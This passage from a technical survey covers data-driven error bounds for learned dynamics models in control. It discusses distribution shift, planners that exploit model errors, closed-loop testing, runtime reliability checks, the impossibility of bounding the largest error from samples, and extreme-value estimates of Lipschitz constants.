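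The main difficulty for a user is choosing τ. The researchers fixed it beforehand, built a shifted system to fit within it, and used 300,000 trajectories to confirm that it did. An engineer with that many trajectories from the deployed machine could skip the correction and calibrate on them directly. Without them, the engineer has to guess τ, and the guarantee may not hold if the actual shift exceeds that guess.

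Pantazis and Chong measure the shift by distance instead. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move samples of the first to turn them into samples of the second. They fit reachable sets directly to recorded trajectories, without a dynamics model, and require each set to allow for every trajectory being moved by up to a radius R. This gives a bound ε on the probability that a new trajectory, moved by up to R, leaves the sets. If the distribution in operation is within Wasserstein distance μ of the recorded one, the probability of leaving them is at most

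ε + μ/R

The extra term arises because trajectories move at most μ on average, so at most a fraction μ/R of them can move further than R.

The same argument works for the maximum residual if the engineer uses w + R as the bound. If R = 0.01 in the running example and the distribution of residuals in operation is within distance 0.0001 of the recorded one, errors exceed 0.03 at most 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 per cent of the time. Increasing R lowers this limit but widens the reachable sets.

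Pantazis and Chong tested their bound on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 steps. They fitted the sets to 1,000 trajectories, then drew 3,000 test trajectories after increasing the spread of the starting states and the noise by about 5 per cent and shifting their averages slightly. For all three set shapes they tried, the share of test trajectories leaving the sets stayed below the bound. They allowed for a shift of μ = 0.0243. In an earlier experiment on the same system, they moved each coordinate by up to 0.03. Using 0.03 as R would make μ/R 0.81, which would leave almost no guarantee. They note that μ/R can grow considerably for very different distributions unless R is adjusted.

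### Planners that seek out the model's errors

The shifts so far came from changes unrelated to where the model is wrong. A planner that optimises against the model can cause a worse shift, because it selects plans with good predicted outcomes, and some of those predictions are good only because the model is wrong.

Suppose a planner draws 50 random inputs in the same way as the validation data and executes the one with the best predicted result. Each input has a 0.3 per cent chance of an error above w. If inputs with such errors always have the best predicted results, the planner chooses one whenever the 50 include one, which happens about 14 per cent of the time. In the earlier notation, Λ is at most 50 for this planner. This limit does not apply to a gradient-based planner, which searches a continuous range of inputs.

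The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) reports that in reinforcement learning, a policy that exploits the model can reach states and actions outside the training data. The model may predict the wrong next state there, and the policy then performs badly on the real system.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines exploitability for systems with finitely many states and actions. A model is exploitable if it ranks some policy strictly above another when the true ranking is strictly the reverse. For policies that may change over time, the paper proves that every model is exploitable unless it ranks all pairs correctly, or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. It extends the result to other large sets of policies, and finds that restricting the choice to a finite set does not guarantee safety either. These results concern the order of policies,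 so the misranked policies could differ very little in value. They don't show that errors will exceed w, but they do show that an engineer can't rule out exploitation by arguing that the model is nearly right.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) tests a planner that improves its actions by gradient steps through a learned model. On a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum swings itself upright, predicted and actual returns differed little over three training seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this is because the planner uses a short horizon and replans at every step. The result covers only one task, and a return adds up rewards over many steps, so it can be accurate even when some one-step errors are large.

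Engineers can limit how much the planner exploits model errors by keeping it in regions with plenty of data, or by penalising plans on which several separately trained models disagree. They should also collect the validation residuals from plans that the planner itself produced. This creates a loop, because the planner uses the disturbance bound w to decide which plans are safe. Changing w therefore changes the plans, the states they visit and the residuals used to set w. Engineers can break the loop by choosing a value of w, freezing the whole system and testing it.

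### Testing the finished system

A closed-loop test replaces most of these assumptions with a count. The engineer freezes the model, the controller and w, runs the machine m separate times under operating conditions, and counts the runs in which any error exceeds w. Binomial tail inversion then gives an upper limit on the probability of an exceedance in a new run. With 100 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

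| Runs with an exceedance, out of 100 | Upper limit for a new run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% |

The result holds even if errors within a run depend on each other or the planner exploits the model. It still requires the test runs to be independent of each other and to resemble later runs. Starting every run from the same position in still air would test only those conditions.

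The engineer can also check the earlier claim against the number of test runs that contain an exceedance. In the running example, the one-step figure implied that at most 15 per cent of 50-step runs would contain one. If 30 of 100 test runs did, the claim would be untenable, because a true probability of 15 per cent would produce a count that high less than once in 1,000 times. The likely causes are distribution shift or reuse of the validation data. An engineer who then raises w needs new runs to test it, because the old ones influenced its value.

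Counting the runs in which the state left its reachable set also helps, because this count is closer to what safety requires. However, a low count may be partly due to slack in the propagation.

Test runs are expensive, and the upper limit on the exceedance rate falls slowly as runs are added. Showing with 95% confidence that the model's error exceeds the bound in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs in which it never does. Many engineers would do most of these runs in a simulator, but the resulting figure would then apply to the simulator, and the difference between the simulator and the real machine would remain unmeasured.

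### Checks during operation

After deployment, a machine can keep measuring the model's prediction errors by comparing the predicted state with the observed state at each step. This needs no data beyond what the controller already uses.

In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, built a controller around such a check. They fitted the disturbance with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty at every state, and took the estimate plus or minus two standard deviations as the disturbance set. During flight, they computed a *reliability margin*, the distance from the measured disturbance to the edge of the set, divided by the largest distance possible inside it. For the interval from −w to w and a residual r, this is

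margin = 1 − r/w

The margin is 1 when the model is exactly right, 0 at the edge of the set and negative outside it. Their controller reacted when the margin fell below 0.1, which corresponds to an error above 0.018 when w = 0.02. It shrank the region in which the machine could move freely, forbidding any state less safe than the current one, and applied the safest available control at the new boundary. They proved that this keeps the system safe if the disturbance bound holds along the boundary of at least one smaller safe region, even if it fails elsewhere.

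The check was tested on a quadrotor's altitude control. One experiment started with a disturbance bound that was deliberately too small, a tenth of an earlier, cautious one. Under the standard method, without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check, it detected the mismatch at once, retreated to the safest region it could identify, and then computed a new disturbance model and safe set.

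The measured disturbance was already outside its set in that experiment, and Akametalu and colleagues state that all theoretical guarantees are lost once this happens. A check of this kind works well when errors build up gradually or the machine has room to retreat, but it cannot prevent a crash caused by the first large error. The method also has to recompute the safe set in batches, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

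*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a more cautious method that maintains a set of models still plausible given the data. It allows only plans that are safe under every model in the set and end in a set of states known to be safe. It looks among those plans for ones that reach states where the models disagree by more than a tolerance, then collects data there to narrow the set of models. The safety guarantee covers the real machine only if its dynamics are among the plausible models, so a sudden change in the machine can still invalidate it.

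An engineer who finds an error of 0.03 in operation will want to raise w from 0.02 to 0.03. One such error is not alarming, since a rate of 0.3 per cent allows about three in 1,000 steps. If conditions have not changed, the 0.3 per cent figure still holds for the new bound, because a larger bound covers at least as many errors. But the error may indicate that conditions have changed, for example because the machine now carries a load. The original 1,000 residuals then no longer apply, and the new error is the only relevant sample. With n = 1, the formula gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 95 per cent of future errors will exceed 0.03.

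So the engineer has to collect a new validation set under current conditions. Even 59 independent transitions would bring the bound down to 5 per cent. The engineer also has to recompute the reachable sets, because the upper end after one step in the running example moves from 1.01 to 1.02. A planner that uses the wider sets will choose different plans.

Repeated updates also raise the chance of a false claim. If the claim for each new w has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one of ten is false could be as high as 50 per cent. The engineer can keep the total chance within 5 per cent by allowing the kth bound a chance of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) of being false, since these chances never add up to more than 0.05. With 1,000 fresh transitions for each update, the bound on ε is 0.37 per cent for the first, 0.48 per cent for the second and 0.77 per cent for the tenth.

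## Why the maximum does not bound every error

Fresh recordings and regular checks keep a coverage figure valid, but the figure always allows for a share of errors above w. Even if every sampling assumption holds, the recordings don't limit how large those errors can be.

### A rare large error

Suppose that 99.99 per cent of a machine's residuals are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 0.01 per cent equal 3, perhaps because the machine occasionally crosses a wet patch of floor. The chance that none of 1,000 independent residuals equals 3 is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. In those cases w is just below 1, although the *endpoint*, the largest value the residual can take, is 3.

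The coverage claim is still true. A w of 0.999 has an exceedance probability of about 0.11 per cent, well below the 0.3 per cent that 1,000 transitions support. But at ten steps a second, an error of 3 occurs about every 17 minutes, and a set inflated by 0.999 does not allow for it.

If the sample misses the wet patch, further analysis of the same recordings cannot reveal the larger error. Suppose a second machine's residuals all fall evenly between 0 and 1. The first machine's 1,000 residuals then follow exactly the same distribution as the second machine's, so no calculation can tell the two apart. A sample of 29,956 would contain an error of 3 with 95 per cent probability, but to choose that sample size the engineer would need to know that such errors occur 0.01 per cent of the time.

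A region sampled this rarely can still be wide. If the engineer samples the domain uniformly, a square that holds 0.01 per cent of a two-variable domain spans 1 per cent of each variable's range. With six variables, a box that holds the same share of the domain spans 22 per cent of each range, and with twelve it spans 46 per cent.

### No finite limit works for every distribution

An engineer might allow for unseen errors by adding a margin, for instance by doubling w or extrapolating from the ten largest residuals. Let U be the output of any such rule: a finite number computed from n residuals and meant as an upper limit on the endpoint. For every rule, there is a distribution with a finite endpoint on which the rule almost always fails. The proof constructs it:

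1. Take any distribution F with a finite endpoint, such as the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and choose a small probability δ.
2. Since U is always finite, there is a number M, at least as large as the endpoint of F, such that U ≤ M with probability at least 1 − δ/2 when the residuals come from F.
3. Let G be the distribution that gives a draw from F with probability 1 − p and the value M + 1 with probability p. Its endpoint is M + 1.
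4. Set p = δ/(2n). A sample of n residuals from G then contains no M + 1 with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
5. Such a sample is an ordinary sample from F, on which U is at most M with probability at least 1 − δ/2. So under G the rule falls short of the endpoint with probability at least 1 − δ.

Even ten times the largest residual in a validation set of 1,000 transitions may not bound every error. Suppose residuals are uniform between 0 and 1, except that an error of 11 occurs on average once in 100,000 transitions. About 99 per cent of validation sets will not contain that error, and the bound computed from them will be at most 10.

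The distribution in this proof depends on the rule and on n. For any one machine with a finite endpoint, the maximum approaches the endpoint as independent recordings accumulate. But the engineer cannot know when to stop, because the sample size needed depends on how rare the worst errors are. Stopping once the maximum has stayed the same for 10,000 transitions does not solve this, because under F that procedure nearly always stops before some N transitions, and the proof works with N in place of n.

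A rule can avoid failure by sometimes answering "no finite limit". But if the rule holds with confidence 1 − β for every distribution, letting p shrink towards zero in step 3 shows that it must give this answer with probability at least 1 − β on every distribution, including harmless ones. A rule with 95 per cent confidence would therefore give no number at least 95 per cent of the time.

The argument goes back to *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956), whose main result concerns the mean. A value M that occurs with probability p adds about pM to the mean, so a large enough M can shift the mean by any amount, however small p is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a modern version, in which any interval for the mean that is valid for all distributions with a finite mean has infinite expected length. *Impossible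 Inference in Econometrics* (2016) traces this to total variation, the distance between distributions used earlier for shifts in operation. For any two numbers, a distribution whose mean is the first can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount in total variation so that its mean is the second.

Chen (2023) works through the proofs in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* and explains that the result extends to the endpoint. Chen calls a quantity "uncontrollable" if no finite upper limit on it can be guaranteed at any positive confidence, and gives the variance, the difference between the mean and the median, and the endpoint as examples.

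Tibshirani and Wasserman (1988), in *Sensitive parameters*, generalised the idea to any quantity that a small change in the distribution can move a long way, and showed that no useful confidence procedure exists for it without further assumptions. The endpoint of the error distribution is one such quantity. The level q that new residuals exceed 0.3 per cent of the time is usually much less sensitive, since adding a few large errors per million barely moves it. The sample can therefore support a claim about 99.7 per cent of future errors, but not about all of them without further assumptions.

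Statisticians avoid the result for the mean by adding assumptions. Romano and Wolf (2000), for example, assume that all values lie in a known range. That assumption does not help with the endpoint, because the top of the range is already an upper limit on it. In the running example, if the machine and the model both stay between 0 and 1.2, no error can exceed 1.2. That bound is sound, but it is 60 times w.

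A weaker assumption is that the values are never negative, which is true of residuals. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) relies on this assumption for finite-sample inference about the mean. But nonnegativity alone gives no useful upper confidence limit on the mean, as Chen's notes set out to show. Large observations are evidence of a large mean, but a sample without them does not show that the mean is small. Similarly, w is always a valid lower limit on the endpoint, but nonnegativity alone gives no useful upper limit on it.

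### Noise with no largest value

In the wet-patch example, the error had a finite limit that the sample missed. If outside disturbances follow a normal distribution, also called *Gaussian noise*, there is no such limit, because an error of any size can occur. The expected maximum is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 draws and about 4.9 for a million. If errors of either sign count, as they do in a residual, the figures are about 3.4 and 5.0. The expected maximum rises by only about half with a thousand times as much data, but it grows without limit as more data are added.

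Suppose the model in the running example is exactly right and the machine has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.006. A validation set of 1,000 then typically gives a w of about 0.02. Errors above 0.02 occur about once in 1,200 steps, and errors above 0.03 about once in 1.7 million steps, or once every two days at ten steps a second. If the machine runs indefinitely, this noise will eventually produce an error larger than any finite bound.

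This failure is much milder than the one in the wet-patch example. If the noise is Gaussian, errors three times as large as w would not occur in any realistic period of operation. An engineer who knows the noise is Gaussian can calculate how rare each size of error is, but 1,000 recordings cannot establish that it is Gaussian. If a machine has Gaussian noise except on a wet patch that produces errors of 0.06 once in 10,000 steps, 1,000 recordings will miss the patch about nine times in ten. The residuals are then as likely to pass any test of normality as those from a machine without a wet patch.

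Real disturbances have some physical limit, since no gust of wind is infinitely strong. To use that limit in a sound bound, the engineer has to get it from physics or from the equipment's specifications.

### What a smoothness assumption adds

Suppose there is no noise, so the error is a fixed function of the state and input, and the engineer also knows how fast it can change. Write z for a state and input together, and r(z) for the size of the error there. If the error has a Lipschitz constant L, then for any z and any sampled point zᵢ,

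r(z) ≤ r(zᵢ) + L‖z − zᵢ‖

Let h be the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample. Choosing the nearest sample for zᵢ makes the last term at most Lh, and r(zᵢ) is at most w, so everywhere in the domain

r(z) ≤ w + Lh

This *covering bound* is sound. It rules out the wet-patch problem because the error cannot jump from below 1 to 3 between neighbouring states. L is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the machine and the model, since the error is their difference.

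In the running example, the model's constant is 0.9. If the engineer knows from physics that the machine's constant is at most 1.1, then L is 2. If 1,000 samples sit at the centres of equal cells across the domain from 0 to 1.2, then h is 0.0006 and the sound bound is 0.0212, only slightly larger than w. If the engineer draws the 1,000 points at random instead, the largest gap between neighbours is typically about 0.009, and the bound rises to about 0.029.

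If outside disturbances have size at most v̄, the bound grows from w + Lh to w + Lh + 2v̄, because a disturbance may have cancelled up to v̄ of the model's error in the recorded data and another may add up to v̄ in operation. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so v̄ and the bound are both infinite.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) applied the covering bound to a neural network controller in *ReachNN*. They replaced the network with a polynomial, which reachability software handles more easily, and needed a sound bound on the difference between the two. Their method divides the region into cells, measures the difference at the centre of each cell, takes the largest, and adds L times the diagonal of a cell. No point is more than half a diagonal from the centre of its cell, but the network and the polynomial can each change at rate L, so the difference between them can change by up to L times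 the full diagonal. They proved that the result converges to the exact largest difference as the cells shrink. They also derived a bound that needs no samples, but found it often far too cautious in practice.

Huang and colleagues could compute both functions at any point and calculate L from the network's weights. An engineer can do this for the learned model but not for the machine. An estimate of L from recorded transitions has the same weakness as w, because it is also a largest observed value. Some machines have no finite L. For example, when a robot's foot may or may not touch the ground, two almost identical states can lead to very different next states.

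### The price in many dimensions

To keep the added term below a chosen δ, Huang and colleagues divide each side of the region into L × (length of the side) × √m/δ parts, rounded up, where m is the number of variables. With L = 1, sides of length 1 and δ = 0.1, this gives 225 cells for two variables, 160,000 for four and 244 million for six. Their benchmark systems had two to four state variables.

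Dietrich and colleagues, who tested reachable sets on held-out runs, proved that this growth is unavoidable. Suppose an engineer knows two things: the error has Lipschitz constant L, and at most a share ε of the domain has errors above w. For simplicity, let the domain be a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, sampled uniformly. They showed that the error can still exceed w by

Lε^(1/d)

The proof uses an error function with a cone-shaped peak at the centre of the ball. The error at a point x is max(0, w + δ − L‖x‖), which exceeds w only in the smaller ball ‖x‖ < δ/L. Volume scales with the dth power of the radius, so the smaller ball holds a share (δ/L)ᵈ of the domain. Setting this share equal to ε gives δ = Lε^(1/d), the height of the peak above w.

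The next table gives this height for L = 1, using the ε that each number of transitions supports with 95 per cent confidence.

| Transitions | ε | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 6 | d = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

An error with L = 1 can change by at most 1 between the centre of the ball and its edge. In twelve dimensions, 10,000 transitions can still miss a peak of height 0.5, because a ball of half the radius holds only 0.02 per cent of the volume and random samples rarely land in it. A peak at the edge of the domain could be even higher for the same ε, because part of it would lie outside the domain.

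The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the dimension d when each sample is chosen using earlier results. Suppose an engineer picks N points this way and every residual is exactly w. Balls of radius γ/L around the points cover at most a fraction N(γ/L)ᵈ of the domain's volume. If N is less than (L/γ)ᵈ, some point lies further than γ/L from all of them, and the error there could be w + γ without contradicting L or any measurement. For L = 1 and γ = 0.1, ruling this out takes at least 100 points in two dimensions, a million in six and a trillion in twelve. At ten transitions a second, collecting a million points takes 28 hours and collecting a trillion takes about 3,200 years.

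Dietrich and colleagues use these results to argue against *de-randomising* a data-driven guarantee, that is, enlarging a set until a probabilistic statement becomes certain. Such a guarantee involves two probabilities, the exceedance probability ε and the confidence 1 − β. Some researchers have tried to remove only one of them, for instance by using a Lipschitz constant to turn "at most 0.3 per cent of errors exceed w" into "no error exceeds w plus a margin", which still holds only with confidence 1 − β.

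Dietrich and colleagues object that removing one layer of probability takes essentially as many samples as removing both. An engineer with a Lipschitz constant can place the samples on a grid, cover the region around each, and get a guarantee that involves no probability. They conclude that removing the probability is rarely worth the samples it requires where sampling is acceptable.

### Whether structure lowers the price

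The exponent in (L/γ)ᵈ comes from assuming that the engineer knows only L about the error, which is seldom true of a real machine. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) computes guaranteed reachable sets from a single short trajectory and *side information*, such as limits on how fast the dynamics change, constraints on the states, known parts of the equations, or knowledge that some variables do not affect others. Its algorithm, DaTaReach, combines the data and side information into a set of possible rates of change for every state and input, then encloses every motion consistent with that set. More data and side information give tighter sets.

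Djeumou and colleagues' approach can tolerate noisy measurements, and the sets it computes contain the true reachable set, though they acknowledge that the sets are sometimes conservative. They contrast it with earlier methods based on fitted models, which need far more data and give only probabilistic guarantees.

Knowing which variables each equation depends on can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The quadrotor model in Dietrich and colleagues' experiments has six state variables and two inputs, so d is 8, and with L = 1 and γ = 0.1 the count is 100 million samples. But the horizontal and vertical accelerations each depend only on the thrust and the tilt angle, and the angular acceleration depends only on the tilt angle, its rate of change and the commanded angle. An engineer who knew this and could measure accelerations could cover the three unknown functions separately. Ignoring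 constant factors, that takes 100 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,200 samples.

The learned model has to share the assumed structure. If the network that predicts horizontal acceleration also takes height as an input, its error can depend on height even though the real acceleration does not. The assumed structure also has to match the real system. On a real quadrotor, air drag makes acceleration depend on velocity, and thrust depends on height near the ground. An engineer who left these effects out would get a bound that only appears to be guaranteed.

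If a function is known to be *monotone*, meaning that it never decreases as its input increases, the engineer can bound the error between samples without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the machine in the running example is monotone, and the engineer records that starts at 1.000 and 1.001 lead to 0.905 and 0.907. Every start in between must then lead somewhere between 0.905 and 0.907. The model predicts values from 0.9 to 0.9009 for these starts, so its error is at most 0.007. With many variables, though, the engineer still has to surround every part of the domain with samples.

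Djeumou and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of Dietrich and colleagues, who point out that the side information needed to turn a probabilistic guarantee into a certain one is often sufficient for a conventional guaranteed calculation. The two groups differ over how often such information is available. It often is for a machine with well-understood mechanics and a few uncertain terms, and the exponential scaling then applies only to the number of variables in those terms. For a network that predicts the motion of soft objects from dozens of variables, nobody knows of such a structure.

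The source of the side information also matters. Djeumou and colleagues say it may come from elementary physics or directly from the data, and they illustrate this in their simulations. A Lipschitz bound estimated from the data would make the guarantee depend on a finite sample again.

### Searching for bad cases

An engineer can also look for large errors deliberately. Ledda, Deplano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Certification of Autoencoder-based Models for Dynamical Systems* for neural networks that predict a system's next output from its last 100 inputs and outputs. They wrote both the network and the true system as constraints in an optimisation problem, with binary variables marking which linear piece of each neuron is active. They then used a solver to search for the input sequence with the largest squared error.

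| Simulated system | Largest squared error found | Size of the error | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, three state variables | 56.40 | 7.5 | 0.26 s |
| Vehicle with gears | 58.98 | 7.7 | 0.90 s |
| Two water tanks | 31.92 | 5.6 | 4.14 s |

Ledda and colleagues limited the vehicle's speed to between 0 and 10, so an error of 7.7 is most of the allowed range. The training data help explain such large errors. The networks learned from step signals whose amplitudes came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but for the vehicle and the tanks the solver could choose any input between −4 and 4 and change it at every step. A validation set drawn like the training data would hardly ever contain such input sequences.

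For the water tanks, Ledda and colleagues state that they found only a lower bound on the worst error, because the problem is nonconvex and the solver may have missed a larger one. A solver can also give an upper bound if it proves that no unexplored sequence produces a larger error. That proof, like the box-splitting search of Mathiesen and colleagues, needs more than recordings of the true system.

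Once a sample has hit a peak, search is still much better than random sampling at measuring the peak's height. Most of the volume inside the cone-shaped peak described above is near its edge, so a random point inside it is on average d/(d + 1) of the way from the centre to the edge, where the excess is only 1/(d + 1) of the peak's height. In six dimensions with 10,000 transitions, the peak can be 0.26 high, and the excess at a random hit averages about 0.04. Moving uphill from that hit would find the full 0.26, but the first hit still takes about 3,300 random tries on average if ε is 0.0003.

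Each larger error that a search finds raises the lower limit on the endpoint. A search that finds none leaves the upper limit unchanged, because without a further assumption the errors at untested points could be any size. If the engineer knows L, the search can also establish an upper limit, because a sample with residual r shows that no error exceeds b within a distance (b − r)/L of it. In the running example, with L = 2 and b = 0.03, a sample with a residual of 0.02 covers 0.005 on each side, and one with a residual of 0.004 covers 0.013. Covering the whole domain takes 120 well-placed samples if every residual is 0.02 and 47 if every residual is 0.004. If the true L is larger than 2, the covered intervals may contain errors above 0.03.

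## Estimating the largest possible error with extreme value theory

The endpoint of the residuals and the Lipschitz constant of the error are both largest values, and a finite sample can miss either. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. Engineers have used it to estimate the largest error that could occur from the largest errors they recorded. This is consistent with the proof that no rule bounds the endpoint of every distribution, because the theory assumes that the distribution thins out regularly towards its largest values and that the sample is large enough to show how.

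### Three limits for the largest value

A *block maximum* is the largest of m independent draws from one distribution. An engineer can collect a sample of block maxima by recording many blocks of m residuals and keeping the largest from each. These maxima tend to increase with m, so statisticians subtract one number from them and divide by another, both depending on m, to keep their distribution stable. The *Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem*, which is roughly the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages, states that if the distribution of the rescaled maxima approaches a limit that is not a single fixed value, the limit belongs to one of three families.

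| Family | Probability that a maximum is at most y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)) | none |
| Fréchet | exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−c)) for y above a, otherwise 0 | none |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, otherwise 1 | a |

The parameters a, b and c are the location, scale and shape, and b and c are positive. In the first two families the probability never reaches 1, so a maximum can exceed any level. In the reverse Weibull family the probability reaches 1 at y = a. If the maxima are known to follow this family, the fitted value of a is an estimate of the largest possible error.

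For example, if residuals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the largest of 50 is at most 0.98 with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.364. The reverse Weibull distribution with a = 1, b = 0.02 and c = 1 gives 0.368. The agreement improves with larger blocks, and the location a is exactly the largest possible residual.

The shape parameter c describes how quickly the residuals thin out near the endpoint. The share of residuals within a small distance s of the endpoint is proportional to sᶜ. If the residuals are uniformly distributed, c is 1. For the cone-shaped peak described earlier, sampled uniformly in d dimensions, c equals d, because errors within s of the maximum come only from a small ball around the tip, whose volume is proportional to sᵈ.

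A finite endpoint does not guarantee a reverse Weibull limit. If the probability that a residual lies within a distance s of the endpoint falls faster than any power of s as s goes to zero, the limit is Gumbel. If a residual has a positive probability of equaling the endpoint, the maxima have no nondegenerate limit.

### Fitting an endpoint to residuals

An engineer with n independent residuals can estimate the endpoint in five steps:

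1. Divide the residuals into k blocks of m, for example 20 blocks of 50.
2. Take the largest residual in each block.
3. Fit the three numbers a, b and c to the k maxima by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the values that make the observed maxima most probable.
4. Test the fit, and stop if it fails or if a family without an endpoint fits better.
5. Take the fitted location â as the estimate of the endpoint, and add a margin to get an upper confidence limit.

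The usual margin is Φ⁻¹(ρ) times the standard error of â, which measures how much â would vary between samples. Φ⁻¹(ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.975, it is 1.96. This margin assumes that the error in â is normally distributed, which holds for large k only if c is above 2. Evenly spread residuals have c = 1, so the formula does not apply to them, and for c below 1 maximum likelihood fails.

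Statistical software often merges the three families into one, the *generalised extreme value distribution*. Its shape ξ is negative for the reverse Weibull (where ξ = −1/c), zero for the Gumbel and positive for the Fréchet. When ξ is negative, the endpoint is μ − σ/ξ, where μ is the location and σ the scale, so the location that the software reports is not the endpoint.

The usual check of the fit is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. It finds the largest gap between the fitted probabilities and the observed proportions and rejects the fit if chance would rarely produce a gap that large. With 20 maxima, the gap has to reach about 0.29 before the test rejects at the 5 per cent level, so many wrong distributions pass. The standard tables also apply only if the engineer fixed the distribution in advance. Fitting it to the same maxima shrinks the gap, so the test rejects even less often.

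Block maxima waste data, because the second-largest residual of one block may be larger than the maximum of another. The *peaks-over-threshold* method instead keeps every residual above a high threshold u. A companion theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, states that under the same conditions the excesses r − u approach a *generalised Pareto distribution* as u rises:

P(r − u > y, given r > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

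The shape ξ is the same as before. If it is negative, the endpoint is u − σ/ξ. If it is zero, the formula becomes an exponential distribution with mean σ. A simple way to fit it is to match the mean m and variance s² of the excesses:

ξ = ½(1 − m²/s²) and σ = ½m(1 + m²/s²)

Using larger blocks or a higher threshold brings the data closer to the theorem's limiting distribution but leaves fewer values for the fit.

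### Bounding a learned model through its slopes

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, applied block maxima to neural network models of robots. They fitted the slopes of the model error, not the residuals. Write e(z) for the error vector at a state and input z. The slope between two sampled points is

‖e(z₁) − e(z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

The Lipschitz constant L of the error is the smallest number that no slope exceeds, so it is the upper endpoint of the distribution of slopes. In 1996, Wood and Zhang proposed estimating L as an endpoint for functions of one variable.

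The largest sampled slope usually falls short of L, and the shortfall grows with the dimension. Suppose the error rises with slope L in one direction and is constant in all others. Two random points give the full slope only if the line between them runs in that direction. In twelve dimensions, the largest slope among 1,000 random pairs is typically about 0.8L, and only about one pair in 36,000 gives more than 0.9L. Knuth and colleagues used extreme value theory to extrapolate from the sampled slopes to L.

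Their algorithm draws blocks of random pairs, keeps the largest slope in each, fits a reverse Weibull distribution and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 per cent level. If the fit passes, the estimate L̂ is the fitted location plus the margin Φ⁻¹(ρ) times its standard error. The covering bound then limits the error everywhere in a trusted domain:

E = L̂h + e_T

Here h is the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest training point, and e_T is the largest training error. In the one-dimensional illustration, h is 0.363, the Lipschitz constant is 0.192 and the largest training error is 0.116, so E is 0.186. The bound holds even though training errors are smaller than errors elsewhere, because the slope term allows for the difference. The argument requires a machine without noise.

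The trusted domain is a union of balls of radius r around the training points that remain after removing those with unusually large errors. The algorithm starts with a small r, estimates L as L̂, computes E, and enlarges r until r exceeds E. It fails if L̂ reaches 1. The loop reuses the estimation data because it stops as soon as the estimate is low enough, and the stated probability ρ does not account for this.

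Given this bound, the planner keeps the robot inside the trusted domain and accepts a step only if some input would bring the model back to the plan in one step. The method therefore requires at least as many inputs as states, but errors do not build up, and the robot stays within E of the plan as long as L̂ and two other estimated constants are large enough. Knuth and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems.

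| System | Training transitions | Transitions for estimating L | Fit-test p-value | Fitted location | Error bound E | Worst tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.43 | 0.205 | 0.134 | 0.008 or 0.011 |
| Robot arm, seven joints | 2,475 | 275 | 0.58 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
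| Robot arm with obstacles | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.37 | 0.156 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

No run exceeded its bound, but the margins varied widely. The quadrotor's worst tracking error was less than a tenth of the bound, whether one uses the 0.011 in the paper's text or the 0.008 in its results table. The worst error of the arm among obstacles, over 20 runs, was 96 per cent of the bound. A planner that ignored the bound failed badly, straying from its plans on the two-variable system by 8.7 on average, compared with 0.099 for the new planner.

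These runs test E but provide little evidence about the probability ρ attached to it. Checking a claim of 97.5 per cent would require repeating the whole estimation many times on a system whose true L is known and counting how often L̂ is below the true value.

The planner needs three constants, the Lipschitz constant of the error and those of two parts of the learned model. With independent samples and ρ = 0.975 for each constant, all three estimates are large enough with probability 0.975³, or about 0.93. Knuth and colleagues note that this probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large blocks, and the experiments were sometimes far from that limit. The 275 samples for the first arm model form at most 137 separate pairs, so blocks of ten pairs would leave 13 maxima for fitting three parameters. The two constants of the learned model could instead be bounded soundly from the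 network weights, without recordings, but the tool the team considered for this could not handle networks as large as theirs.

### Fewer inputs, and noise

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, removed the requirement of one input per state variable by using a controller that makes nearby trajectories converge. They estimated the constants that describe the controller's behaviour with the same method used for L. The safety probability is again the product of the separate probabilities, which is 0.88 for five constants at 0.975 each. Only the Lipschitz constant of the error needs new recordings, since the other four describe learned functions that the engineer can evaluate anywhere. They tested the method on systems with up to 22 dimensions, but still assumed training data without noise.

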